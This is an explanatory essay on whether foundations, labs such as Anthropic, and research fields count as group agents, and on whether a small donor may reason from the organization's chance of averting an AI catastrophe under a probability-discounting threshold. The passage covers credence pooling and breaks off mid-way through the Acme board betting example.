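# Foundations and research organizations as group agents, and whether their members may borrow their chance of success

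## Why does it matter whose chance of success is counted?

A group agent is an organized group, such as a company, a charitable foundation or a research laboratory, that forms its own beliefs and aims and acts on them fairly coherently. Philosophers disagree about which groups qualify and what a group's beliefs amount to. This disagreement has practical consequences for people who fund or carry out work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. One researcher or donor has a very small chance of being the reason a catastrophe doesn't happen, while a large funder or laboratory may have a chance thousands of times greater. Someone who thinks people should ignore very small probabilities could therefore reject the work when reasoning from their own chance but support it when reasoning from the organization's.

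### A likely catastrophe and an unlikely rescue

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a post of April 24 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Thornley (2026) rejects two views in a long-running debate. One is that anyone who works on AI safety has fallen for a Pascal's mugging, meaning that they have been persuaded to make a sacrifice for a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. The other is that this cannot be so, because p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, is high.

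Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "Pascal's mugging", and the standard version of the story comes from Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's credence (his degree of belief, stated as a probability) that the mugger both can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal maximizes expected value, which means he multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. The promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over. If his credence had been lower, the mugger could have promised enough extra days to get the wallet anyway.

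In Thornley's own story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by is almost certain that the stranger is lying. The stranger protests that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because the disaster he is offering to prevent has a probability of 50%.

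Nobody should find that persuasive. The 50% is the baseline risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens whatever the agent does. The passer-by needs the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that the catastrophe would happen if the agent did not act and would not happen if the agent did. A high baseline risk allows for a high chance of making a difference but does not establish one.

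Thornley also says that the chance is high enough for most readers of the post, who are perhaps four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies at a time when little is settled. This part of the case is thin, because a short chain of acquaintances shows that influence could reach the top but not how often it does. One reader pointed out that small chances of averting a catastrophe come with small chances of causing one, and that people in the field suspect some of each other's respected projects of making one more likely. Thornley agreed that the calculation should include both chances.

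Another commenter objected that Thornley had mistaken the audience, because people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society or the United States government should do, and they assume that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley largely agreed. The argument needs a further premise, that if catastrophe is likely then the agent has a good chance of averting it. Thornley considers this premise safe enough to leave unstated when the agent is a government or the whole world, but far too doubtful when the agent is one person choosing a career. A third participant thought the worry was mistaken even for one person, provided that many small actions add up to a large change in the risk.

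So the same reply can work for a government and fail for a citizen. Foundations, laboratories and research fields lie somewhere in between.

### How small is too small?

An expected-value maximizer would not accept Pascal's mugging as an objection, because expected value theory counts every probability, however small. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) describes a choice that makes many people want to abandon the theory. One option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives, which is a million lives in expectation. Maximizing expected value means taking the second option, which will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

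One way out is to set a discounting threshold, a probability below which a possibility is ignored in deciding what to do. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the eighteenth century, and *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), a doctoral thesis, collects some of the thresholds suggested since. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people in his time did not worry about. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's probability of dying within 24 hours, which he thought would worry nobody. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton assumes that a fair coin will not land tails 50 times in a row, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He adds that the threshold is subjective within reason, so two people may choose different ones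 without either being irrational.

These proposals span eleven orders of magnitude. As a reference point, Greaves and MacAskill use the risk of dying from cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles, about one in a million. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against risks of that size without being considered fanatical.

### One funder or 100,000 donors

Kosonen works through an example with figures that follow Greaves and MacAskill. It concerns an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects on a comparable scale. Suppose that the probability of such a catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years is 0.1%, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would remove 1% of that risk. Both numbers are judgements without hard data behind them, though their authors meant them to err on the low side. The chance of making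 a difference that belongs to the whole billion is then

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A donor with $10,000 has one part in 100,000 of that sum. If the effect is proportional to the money, the donor's chance is

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion.

Greaves and MacAskill think the proportional assumption is roughly right. Organizations that work on these risks accept small gifts and would do more with more money. If the effect of a dollar changes with scale, Greaves and MacAskill expect later dollars to achieve less than earlier ones.

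The example also illustrates Thornley's point about baseline risk. In the survey of AI researchers that Kosonen cites, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, fifty times the figure used here. At 5%, the donor's chance would rise to 1 in 200 million. If the catastrophe were certain and the billion still removed 1% of the risk, the donor's chance would rise only to 1 in 10 million.

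Kosonen estimates that about 12 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another 87,000 years, with a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. On that estimate, the funder's billion dollars saves 120 million lives in expectation, and each donor's $10,000 gift saves 1,200. A hundred thousand such gifts total $1 billion and also save 120 million lives in expectation. The two totals are equal whatever value one puts on the future, because 100,000 chances of 1 in 10 billion have the same total expected value as one chance of 1 in 100,000. An expected-value maximizer is therefore indifferent between one funder with a billion dollars and many small donors with the same total, so long as the money goes to the same work.

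The alternative in Kosonen's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and saves a life for a little over $4,000. A gift of $10,000 saves about 2.5 lives there, and at the same price $1 billion would save 250,000. AI safety comes out 480 times better for both the donor and the funder, so by this standard both should choose it.

With a discounting threshold of 1 in a million, the funder and the donor choose differently. The funder's chance is ten times the threshold, so it counts in full and the funder gives to AI safety. The donor's chance is 10,000 times smaller than the threshold, so the donor treats it as zero and buys bednets, which save 2.5 lives. Every other donor reasons the same way, so the entire billion goes to bednets. A single owner of the same money, with the same credences, values and threshold, would have given all of it to AI safety.

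How often this happens depends on the threshold. Still using the proportional assumption, the last column below gives the smallest gift to AI safety whose chance of success would reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Funder (1 in 100,000) | Donor (1 in 10 billion) | Smallest gift that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | fails | fails | $10 billion |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | passes | fails | about $690 million |
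| 1 in 1 million | passes | fails | $100 million |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | passes | passes | 5 cents |

Under Monton's threshold, whose chance one counts makes no difference in this example, and under Buffon's even the billionaire should buy bednets. The conflict arises for people whose threshold lies between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100,000. This wide range includes most of the risks that people ordinarily call negligible.

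It also matters what a person ignores. The simplest rule ignores improbable outcomes, but this doesn't support the donor's reasoning, because the outcome at issue is an AI catastrophe with a probability of 0.1%, which is too high to ignore. Kosonen finds that the donor's reasoning fits better with a rule called state discounting, which ignores improbable states of the world. The example has three states. In the first, the catastrophe happens whatever the donor does (probability about 0.001). In the second, it happens unless the donor gives (1 in 10 billion). In the third, it doesn't happen whatever the donor does (about 0.999). If the donor ignores the second state, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing.

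Kosonen objects that the rule's division into three states looks arbitrary, since a fine enough division would make every state negligible. Dividing states by the value of their outcomes looks less arbitrary, but Kosonen points out that the rule can then rank one option above another even though it is worse in one state and better in none. Someone who replaces state discounting with another version may avoid the donor's problem altogether. One alternative, tail discounting, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two extremes. Kosonen argues that under this version, people should normally still reduce the risk of extinction, even by a very small amount.

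Many people reason like the donor without a worked-out theory of discounting, and defenders of work on the far future take them seriously. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the donor's argument the strongest of three attempts to use discounting against longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in deciding what to do. Greaves and MacAskill grant that the probabilities may be problematically small for an individual even when they are not for a society. They looked for an everyday precaution with as small a chance of making a difference as the donor's. The closest they found was wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. That is still ten times the donor's chance, and they doubt that people wear seat belts because of so small a reduction in risk.

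They are inclined to trust the verdict about society and distrust intuitions about very low probabilities, which means giving up the threshold. Someone who wants to keep the threshold would most naturally appeal to the group's chance of success. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* rejects outright the habit of ignoring problems on which one person is unlikely to matter but people together have a serious effect. Kosonen argues that anyone who discounts small probabilities must ask whether the collective has a non-negligible chance of success.

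Suppose the donor gives the $10,000 to a large foundation that works on AI safety, and hopes to rely on the foundation's chance of success. Is the foundation an agent with a probability of its own? Unlike a hundred thousand strangers with a billion dollars between them, a foundation decides jointly how to use its money. But its trustees may hold quite different credences, and it is not obvious which of these, if any, is the foundation's.

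The organization's chance of success, measured against a world in which it does not act, is uncertain. The 1 in 100,000 figure above assumes a hypothetical billion, carefully spent. A real foundation might do much better or much worse, and some of its projects could raise the risk.

The donor's marginal chance, the amount that one more person or dollar adds given what everyone else does, is still tiny after the gift arrives. The donor borrows the organization's chance by using it in place of this marginal chance when deciding what to do. If borrowing is legitimate, the donor can keep the threshold of 1 in a million and still support AI safety. If it is not, the donor should buy bednets, while agreeing that the foundation is right to spend its own money on AI safety.

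## When is a foundation, a laboratory or a research field an agent?

A donor who wants to reason from a foundation's chance of success needs to know whether the foundation is an agent or only a convenient name for the people who run it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential answer in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, an agent has representations of how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and can act coherently on both. A group could meet these conditions because none of them requires a brain.

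In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) illustrates the conditions for agency with a robot that stands fallen bottles upright on a table. Its sensors register which bottles are lying down, and it adjusts its approach to the size and distance of each one. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent because it copes with so little variation. The robot can still be an agent if it misjudges a bottle in bad light or knocks one to the floor, because an agent only has to be reliable in normal conditions.

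Most groups of people do not meet this standard. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) calls a set of people who do not reason together an aggregate. Pedestrians on a street are an aggregate, and so are the 100,000 small donors in Kosonen's example. People who carry out one plan together have shared agency. Pettit's example is a crowd on a beach who see a child drowning and form a human chain into the water to save the child. Nothing about the crowd settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company, a church or a club has procedures for dealing with new situations that keep working when its members change. Pettit reserves the term group agency, or corporate agency, for organizations like these.

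Members of a group agent must knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. They need not do so gladly. A worker whose only alternative is starvation is still part of the company. Members also need some way to find out what the group wants and thinks. Pettit takes the simplest way from Thomas Hobbes, who described groups that authorize a single spokesperson. When the spokesperson announces that the group has a certain aim, the group comes to have it, because the members have agreed to act on such announcements. The alternative is to work out the group's aims and beliefs from many people's votes, which is harder than it looks.

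### Three trustees and one grant

Suppose a foundation will make a grant for AI safety if and only if the risk is serious and the grant would reduce it. Its three trustees, Ada, Ben and Cleo, vote as follows.

| | The risk is serious | This grant would reduce it | Serious and reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

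Each trustee is consistent, but the views that win a majority contradict one another. This is the discursive dilemma, which Pettit developed from a paradox that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges. It arises whenever a majority accepts each premise but only a minority accepts all of them, as here, where only Cleo accepts both.

If the trustees vote only on the last column, the foundation refuses the grant by two votes to one. Pettit calls this the conclusion-centred procedure. Under the premise-centred procedure, the trustees vote on the first two columns and derive the third from the results, and the foundation makes the grant. The foundation could also keep the majority's "no" and give up a premise, perhaps by deciding that the risk isn't serious.

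Requiring unanimity would prevent the contradiction but leave the foundation without a view on any question on which its trustees disagree. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of views the members might hold, give all members equal weight, treat all propositions alike, and always deliver complete and consistent group judgements. The result holds even when only two people judge two propositions and their conjunction. The premise-centred procedure does not treat all propositions alike, since the trustees vote only on the premises and infer the conclusion from the results.

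The trustees could run into the problem without voting on all three questions at once. In March they resolve that the risk is serious. In June a different majority resolves that grants to a certain laboratory reduce it. In September the laboratory applies, and the two resolutions commit the foundation to a grant that most trustees oppose. Pettit's own example is a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If in September it lets a majority vote to increase other spending too, nobody will take it seriously. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose will eventually face such a choice, and that it can't promote its purpose effectively if its judgements contradict one another. He concludes that it must reason as a group and sometimes overrule its members.

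Pettit takes this as evidence that the group has a mind of its own. On a widely held view, a system has beliefs and intentions only if they fit together over time. It must drop a belief when contrary evidence comes in, and act on its aims in the light of what it believes. A group that decides each question by majority vote can fail this test badly. A foundation that holds itself to its earlier judgements can pass, but its view may then differ from what its trustees think. In the starkest of Pettit's cases, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the protection would work, and two that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but the premise-centred procedure commits the company to it.

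Pettit says that a group agent records its beliefs as yes-or-no judgements and can't form degrees of belief the way animals do. A discounting threshold applies to probabilities, so a foundation with only yes-or-no judgements has no probability to compare with the threshold, unless it can derive one by pooling its trustees' credences.

### Real minds, useful readings or figures of speech

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s that talk of group minds is metaphorical. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are. Likewise, a foundation believes that a risk is serious when most of its trustees do. This view works for opinion polls and crowds, but it implies that the foundation in the table believes a contradiction, and it doesn't explain how the foundation comes to make or refuse the grant.

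Philosophers who accept group minds disagree about what they consist in. *Two theories of group agency* contrasts interpretivism, which it attributes to List, Pettit and Deborah Tollefsen, with the functionalism of Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein. For an interpretivist, a group has a belief if ascribing it makes good sense of what the group does. For a functionalist, a group has a belief if something inside the group functions as one, such as a standing resolution that officers consult before they spend money. The paper sides with functionalism because distinct groups can have the same members at all times. If the same three people are the trustees of two foundations, an observer may be unable to tell from their behaviour which foundation holds which view, but the trustees know because they remember what they decided in each role.

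An outsider who wanted to know whether a foundation believes AI is the most serious risk would check different things under the two theories. An interpretivist would look at the foundation's grants, and would doubt that it has this belief if nearly all its money went to museums. A functionalist would ask whether that judgement exists anywhere in the foundation's decision-making and whether it affects the grants.

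Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, questions whether List and Pettit have shown that groups really are agents. In a separate paper, Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict or explain their behaviour, and argues that List and Pettit overlook how members interact strategically. Among the three trustees, for example, Ada thinks the risk is serious but opposes the grant. Under the premise-centred procedure, she can block it by voting "no" on seriousness. The foundation's official view would then be that the risk isn't serious, which only Ben believes. Predicting that result requires knowing what Ada wanted. Pettit can reply that the foundation is still coherent and will still be bound by its resolution next year. But Moen's objection is strong for a small board, where everyone can guess how the others will vote.

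An organization can have a chance of making a difference even if group minds don't exist. Whether a catastrophe would happen without a foundation's grants depends on what the grants pay for, and "the foundation" can simply refer to the people who make them. But a sceptic about group minds must deny that the foundation is an agent with its own reason to act on that chance. "The foundation should take the gamble" must then be shorthand for what its trustees, staff and donors should do, and each of them may have only a small chance of making a difference.

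### Foundations with one donor, and donors in coalition

Many foundations depend on a single donor. They can still be agents, since Hobbes's spokesperson was also a single person whose word set the aims of the whole group. But relying on one donor weakens the case that a foundation has a separate mind, because its views may be no different from the donor's.

Whether a foundation is an agent distinct from its donor depends partly on the terms of the money. If the donor has given an endowment irrevocably to a board with a written policy, the foundation can go on funding AI safety after the donor loses interest in it. If the donor approves every year's budget, the staff are only advising the donor, who makes the decisions. The foundation's chance of success is then roughly the donor's own chance, and someone who gives it $10,000 is contributing to the donor's project.

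By contrast, a coalition of funders starts with many members and no common way of making decisions. Five funders who together save a laboratory from bankruptcy are like the rescuers on the beach. The laboratory might still fail, or a better one might open. If the only way to learn what the coalition would do then is to ask each funder, it has only shared agency. But if the funders have paid into a common fund and agreed to follow a committee that respects its own past decisions, they have created a group agent, even if it has no office and only five members.

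### Who forms Anthropic's will?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had to describe its governance in detail before it could sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

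Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an article for Fortune, explains who holds which votes.

| Who | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (four trustees and one vacancy in October) | elects a majority of the directors |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | casts 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other directors |
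| Holders of Class A shares, the kind the public can buy | share the remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | vote on a few specified matters |
| Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | have no vote on their Class N shares unless the law requires one |

The votes in the table don't give anyone the power to manage the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust helps choose the directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to build and release Claude. Pettit allows for a spokesperson who directs a group's work personally and for one who lets routines run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive is closer to the first kind and its board to the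 second. Two of the founders hold positions at more than one level, with Dario Amodei serving as both director and chief executive and Daniela Amodei as both director and president.

The trust's majority can also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the offering, the trust elected four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders largely to run the company indefinitely and says that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

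Under one provision, if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the votes, those votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a majority of ordinary shares decides. Shareholders who vote on one resolution at a time may well support resolutions that are inconsistent with each other, which is the discursive dilemma. The board would then have to make the results coherent, so during a deadlock it would do more to form the company's will than the voting percentages suggest.

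Anthropic easily meets the conditions for a group agent. It has stated aims, people who can speak for it, and rules for changes of personnel. For example, the founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The company has also outlasted one arrangement for electing its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust that could at first elect one of five directors and would later elect three. Most people in the company, however, have almost no part in forming its will. An engineer who joins because Anthropic might avert a catastrophe is relying on decisions that the executives and the board will make. Pettit requires only that members go along with such decisions, so by his standard the engineer still belongs to the agent.

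### Does a research field believe anything?

The field of AI safety research has no board, no budget of its own and nobody who can speak for it. Its members work for rival companies, universities and charities.

An older dispute is about whether scientific communities can hold beliefs. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks they can, and that a community believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, whatever each thinks in private. A member who openly contradicts the shared view can expect a rebuke, which would help explain why scientists are slow to voice doubts about an established theory. K. Brad Wray replied that a research team can know things as a group but a whole field can't, because a team's members depend on one another's work and organize themselves to reach a goal, and a field lacks that organization.

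Wray's distinction fits AI safety well. Unlike five researchers writing a paper together, the field never has to settle on a conclusion. Even if Gilbert is right and the field does believe, say, that advanced AI could be catastrophic, it would have only one of the three things an agent needs, with no way to decide what to do about that belief.

A research field would also have trouble becoming an agent. In Pettit's theory, a collection of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling because only an agent seems able to undertake that. The puzzle seems manageable for a foundation, since a founder can sign a deed that creates the board before the board has decided anything, but nobody can do this for a research field.

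The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that a research field cannot have obligations, because only organized groups have the kind of ability that obligations require, as Dietz (2019) reports in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*. In one of her examples, three friends come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three push, but two of them dislike the driver and refuse. It would be good if all three pushed, but the third has no duty to push alone. She allows that "we should do this" is sometimes shorthand for what each person should do, as when every gift to a malaria charity pays for a few more bednets. Gifts to AI safety have the same structure if each dollar adds its proportional share. Where people must coordinate, she thinks they should become more responsive to one another or form groups that can act. Other philosophers think that even strangers who witness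 an attack in a subway car can have an obligation as a group.

### A movement that may be neglecting its obligations

Effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing good as effectively as possible, is more organized than a research field and less organized than a foundation. Critics accuse it of neglecting political and economic reform. The philosopher Brian Berkey answered in 2018 that effective altruism already recommends a person's efforts if they would help bring about a valuable reform, and that it is unreasonable to demand those efforts if they would achieve nothing. Dietz thinks this answer misses a problem that appears only when people consider what they could do together.

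Suppose two donors each choose between GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers money to very poor people, and a group lobbying to remove restrictions on immigration. The lobbying succeeds only if both support it. The table shows how many people escape poverty.

| | Second donor gives to GiveDirectly | Second donor gives to the lobbying group |
|---|---|---|
| First donor gives to GiveDirectly | 2 | 1 |
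| First donor gives to the lobbying group | 1 | millions |

If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, but together they leave millions of people in poverty. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete and that its followers should accept that they have a collective obligation to do the most good they can. He thinks the movement's organizations could bear this obligation even on a strict view of which groups can have obligations. On a looser view, he thinks the whole community might bear it too, since its members broadly share values and often work together.

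Dietz is less sure that the effective altruism movement faces such a choice in practice. Members of Giving What We Can, one of its organizations, had donated about $25 million when he wrote. They might have given that money to the campaigns against Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016, but Hillary Clinton outspent Trump by about $370 million and lost. Dietz expects the problem to grow with the movement, because effective altruists look for neglected causes and political campaigns attract a lot of attention.

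Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that this is not what the critics meant, since they reject what the movement tells individuals to do. He also denies that the movement is incomplete, since it already requires its followers to be willing to cooperate and pool resources with others committed to doing the most good. Theories by Donald Regan and Robert Goodin explain this requirement without group obligations. Berkey grants that Dietz has a fairly compelling objection to such theories, but thinks the movement can leave that question open.

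Berkey has the better case that effective altruists don't need a theory of collective obligation, since two willing donors who can talk to each other will both choose the lobbying group without one. Pettit's conditions also count against treating the movement as an agent, because a conference and a set of shared values don't settle what it would do in a new situation. But willingness isn't enough for thousands of donors who never meet. Dietz suggests that they use team reasoning, in which a person acts because the action is their part of the best plan for the group. They would probably still need an organization to learn what the plan is and whether enough others will follow it.

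Dietz also argues that collective and individual obligations need not conflict. He relies on Regan's proof that if a group has produced the best outcome it can, no member could have done better alone, because any better action by a member would also have given the group a better outcome. The proof assumes that the group and its members judge by the same standard. That assumption fails for Kosonen's donors because, under a threshold of 1 in a million, their combined billion counts but a single gift does not, even when everyone else has already given.

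## Can an organization have a probability of its own?

Pettit's group agents hold yes-or-no judgements, but a donor with a discounting threshold needs a probability to compare with that threshold. Suppose a trustee tells the donor that "the foundation gives this programme a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe". The trustee could have reached this number in four ways, each of which might give a different result: summarizing what people at the foundation think, reporting a figure they have agreed to use, inferring the odds from how the foundation spends its money, or estimating what its evidence supports.

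### Four meanings of "the foundation's credence"

A summary, such as the average of the trustees' credences, is the simplest of these. It doesn't require a group mind, and anyone can work it out by asking the trustees. But someone has to decide whose opinions count. Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic summativism about group belief* describes a group in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one, so two experts outvote eight colleagues. A foundation might likewise give most of the weight to the few officers who know the field.

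A summary can also include opinions that don't affect what the group does. In Margaret Gilbert's example, every member of a tribe privately believes that the north is the region of force and destruction, but each hides it for fear of mockery. It sounds odd to say that the tribe believes this. Broncano-Berrocal answers with a board whose members all privately find the chief executive obnoxious and all pretend otherwise. Here it sounds natural to say that the board finds the chief executive obnoxious, so intuitions about such cases don't settle much. This matters to a donor because, if every trustee privately thinks a programme is promising but nobody admits it, the foundation probably won't fund it.

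On Gilbert's own account, the foundation's credence seems to be whatever figure its members have openly agreed to accept. Staff can look up that figure and apply it to every grant, even if some of them privately doubt it. The usual objection is that a group could then believe whatever suited it. The blog post *Believing is said of groups in many ways* discusses two cases from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one, the members of a group have excellent evidence for a claim but jointly accept its opposite, because admitting the truth would make their institution guilty of a serious crime. When the group publicly denies the claim, it seems to be lying, yet on this account it is stating its belief. In the other, people who must quickly predict the winner of a horse race settle on a horse that is everyone's second choice. The post treats the horse race as less of a problem, since individuals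 also form different beliefs when rushed. But a group's control over its beliefs is a serious problem for a donor, because trustees who want to fund AI safety could agree on a figure just above their threshold, and the donor would have no reason to trust it.

One way to identify an organization's beliefs is to look at what it does instead of relying on what its members say. According to *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, a university may pay and promote women less than men even though few people there think women's work is worth less. Saying that the university itself believes this helps explain its conduct. Similarly, a foundation's grants might fit a credence that none of its trustees holds.

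Grants depend on values as well as credences, so it is difficult to infer a probability from them. At Kosonen's price for bednets, a foundation that spends $1 billion on AI safety gives up the chance to save 250,000 lives. If its trustees care only about the 8 billion people now alive, and maximize expected lives saved, the grant makes sense only if it has more than about a 1 in 32,000 chance of saving them all. If they also count Kosonen's 12 trillion future people, 1 in 48 million is enough. The same grant is therefore consistent with a chance above or below a 1 in a million threshold. Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that even a full record of choices doesn't determine beliefs unless one assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world.

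Hedden argues in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality* that a group ought to have the credence that its evidence supports, whatever its members think. This treats groups like individuals, since a person who ignores good evidence also has the wrong credence. The drawback is that perhaps nobody at the foundation holds this credence or knows what it is.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* recommends accepting several meanings of group belief and choosing between them by purpose. A donor who wants to predict a foundation's next grant should look at its agreed figures and past spending. A donor who wants to rely on the foundation's chance of success needs an accurate number, and the evidence matters most for accuracy. In practice the trustees' credences are often the best available guide to the evidence, so a foundation needs a way to combine them.

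### Averaging before or after the evidence

The two best-known rules for pooling credences are linear and geometric. Under linear pooling, the group's credence in a claim A is a weighted average of its members' credences c₁ to cₙ:

C(A) = w₁c₁(A) + w₂c₂(A) + … + wₙcₙ(A).

The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Equal weights are fair to the trustees, but unequal ones may produce a more accurate result. *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* suggests that the right choice may depend on whether fairness or accuracy matters more in the context.

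Geometric pooling multiplies credences instead of adding them. It starts from a list of possibilities, each a complete answer to all the questions under discussion. For each possibility s,

C(s) = k × c₁(s)^w₁ × c₂(s)^w₂ × … × cₙ(s)^wₙ,

where k is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. With two members and equal weights, the group multiplies their two credences, takes the square root, and rescales.

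The choice of rule matters a great deal when probabilities are tiny. Suppose one trustee gives a programme a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and another gives it 1 in a billion. The linear average is about 1 in 20,000, while the geometric average is about 1 in 3.2 million. If the foundation ignores chances below 1 in a million, it should take this one seriously under the linear rule, because one enthusiast can keep that average above the threshold almost alone. It should ignore the same chance under the geometric rule, because one sceptic can pull that average far below the threshold.

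The rules also differ in how they handle new evidence. Suppose one programme officer gives a research agenda a 10% chance of working and another gives it 90%. They agree that a pilot study would succeed 90% of the time if the agenda works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The pilot then succeeds.

If the foundation averages first, it starts at 50%. It then applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. The probability that the agenda works and the pilot succeeds is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that the agenda doesn't work and the pilot succeeds is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The foundation's new credence is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

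If the officers update first, the sceptic's two figures are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the sceptic moves to 50%. The optimist's figures are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the optimist moves to 98.8%. The average of their updated probabilities is about 74%.

| | Before the pilot | After it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical officer | 10% | 50% |
| Optimistic officer | 90% | 98.8% |
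| Linear pooling, average first | 50% | 90% |
| Linear pooling, update first | | 74% |
| Geometric pooling, either order | 50% | 90% |

The gap arises because the optimist predicted the pilot's success better, giving it a probability of 82%, while the sceptic gave it only 18%. Averaging first and then applying Bayes' rule has the same effect as changing the officers' weights to 82% and 18% after the pilot succeeds. Averaging afterwards keeps the weights equal, as if both officers had predicted equally well. Hedden notes that linear pooling can give the same answer in either order if the weights change in the right way after each piece of evidence.

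If a foundation keeps its weights fixed, its staff can manipulate it by delaying information, a risk Dietrich warns about for this kind of group. If the foundation funds only agendas with at least an 80% chance of working, this agenda gets the money if the officers average their probabilities before seeing the pilot's result, but not if they see the result first.

Geometric pooling removes the problem. The officers' odds that the agenda works are 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives even odds, or 50%. The pilot's success multiplies anyone's odds by nine, so the foundation moves to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the officers update first, their odds become 1 to 1 and 81 to 1, which pool to 9 to 1, again 90%.

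Dietrich (2016), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, argues that groups should often update correctly even on evidence that only some members have. Suppose only the sceptic has read the pilot's results, so the sceptic is now at 50% and the other officer is at 90%. Linear pooling gives 70%. Geometric pooling over the four possibilities (the agenda works or doesn't, and the pilot succeeds or fails) still gives 90%, because the sceptic assigns zero to every possibility in which the pilot failed, and one member's zero makes the group's probability for that possibility zero too. This feature is also dangerous, because a trustee who is wrongly certain that nothing can avert a catastrophe would reduce the foundation's chance of averting it to zero, and no evidence from colleagues could raise it.

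### How a board can bet its way to a certain loss

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, give an example of a group that keeps averaging its members' credences. The board of a company called Acme is considering an anvil factory that will make $10,000 if it succeeds and lose $11,000 if it fails. Half the directors put the probability of success at 2/3 and the other half at 1/3. All of them want to maximize expected profit, and they agree to act on their average credence, which is 1/2. This gives the factory an expected loss of $500, so they decline. The directors who are optimistic about anvils are pessimistic about balloons, and vice versa, so their average credence for a balloon factory on the same terms is also 1/2, and they decline that too.

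A stockbroker then offers Acme a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one of the two factories succeeds. Every director thinks the two factories' outcomes are independent. For the directors who favour anvils, the probability of exactly one success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, and the others get the same number. The expected profit is about $560, so the board takes the bet.

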